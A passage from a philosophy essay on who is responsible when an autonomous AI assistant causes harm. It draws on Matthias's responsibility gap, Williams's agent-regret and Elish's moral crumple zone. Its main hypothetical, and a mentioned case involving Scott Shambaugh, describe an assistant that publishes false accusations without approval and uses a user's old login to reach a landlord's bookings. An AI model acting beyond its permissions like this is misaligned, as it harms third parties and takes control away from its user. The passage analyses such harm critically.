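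Dana's assistant fits this description fairly well. The language model may stay the same from day to day, but the assistant can save notes about her and act on them later. Its manual could not list everything it might do after a complaint about a landlord.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter responding to this debate, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The first claim is convincing for most versions of Dana's story. People can be to blame for taking a risk even if they could not predict exactly how it would turn out. The makers of the robot pet could not foresee the gallop, but they could foresee that a fast, heavy toy might hit a child, and they could have limited its speed. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without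 a proper warning, but treats this as a separate issue. It seems closer to the main issue, because people still control the decision to sell or switch on a machine.

He also argues that people often cannot supervise such machines, because the machines work too fast or draw on too much information, or because supervision would cost more than the machines save. That is true of a system that controls sixteen lifts in a skyscraper, but not of an assistant about to publish an accusation, since Dana could approve every public post in less than half an hour a year.

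There is still a gap in blame when everyone has been careful. Suppose Dana had deleted her old logins and kept approvals on, the maker had tested the product thoroughly, and the assistant found a route to the landlord's bookings that no reasonable person would have foreseen. Nobody would deserve blame for that. Ordinary accidents can be like this too. Matthias gives the example of a remote-controlled vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, where the public bears the loss.

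The comparison is less comforting for the landlord, who bears his own loss unless the law makes somebody pay. A company also earns money from selling the assistant, so it may be fair to make the company pay even when it did nothing wrong. If blameless accidents became common, the landlord would still be entitled to an explanation and to some effort to prevent the next one, and somebody could owe him both without deserving blame.

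### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Henry's penance shows how a person can accept responsibility for a harm while denying that he intended it. He may have been more careless than he admitted, and he had strong political reasons to make peace with the Church. But accepting responsibility makes sense even for someone who did nothing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel something that a bystander would not, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on.

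Dana is in a similar position even if she took every reasonable precaution. The posts carry her name, and the assistant was acting for her when it published them. She should take them down, tell readers that they were false, warn the landlord about the bookings and apologise. She can do all this without admitting that she wanted it to happen. If she does nothing because "the AI did it", she deserves blame for that, regardless of how much she deserves for what happened the night before.

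The man behind the article about Scott Shambaugh fell short even if he never ordered the attack. He was slow to stop the assistant, apologized only conditionally and stayed anonymous, so nobody could ask him for more.

Some philosophers think that users accept responsibility earlier, when they give a machine the power to act on their behalf. They argue that if Dana wants the benefit of an assistant that can act for her, she cannot disown its actions when they turn out badly. This is a good reason for her to help put things right, but a weaker reason to make her bear the whole loss, because she did not know how large the risk was when she signed up. The maker also gave the machine the power to act, and knew far more about it.

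### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, people may blame an operator who had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the driver.

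Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. Operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the workers made serious mistakes, but she objects to treating these as the whole explanation, because managers had ignored problems with the pipes for weeks and designers had built a control room that misled operators.

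Dana could easily become a crumple zone. Her name is on the posts, the landlord already dislikes her, and the log contains an angry sentence that looks terrible next to what followed. He doesn't know the engineers who let the assistant publish without asking. The mock jurors showed the same pattern on a small scale when they tended to shift an AI's fault to its user, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves connect this finding to Elish's work.

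But Dana had some control that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked. Nobody required her to use the assistant, and she could have deleted the landlord's login in a minute. If she read a clear warning and turned off approvals because they annoyed her, calling her a crumple zone would excuse her from blame she deserves.

Approval requests can also create a crumple zone. Suppose a maker wears Dana down with vague requests, then blames her for approving one when something goes wrong. Her approval gave her hardly any more control than the operators had over the water level, so most of the blame should stay with the people who designed the requests. But if she read the full accusation before clicking "Post", most of the blame is hers.
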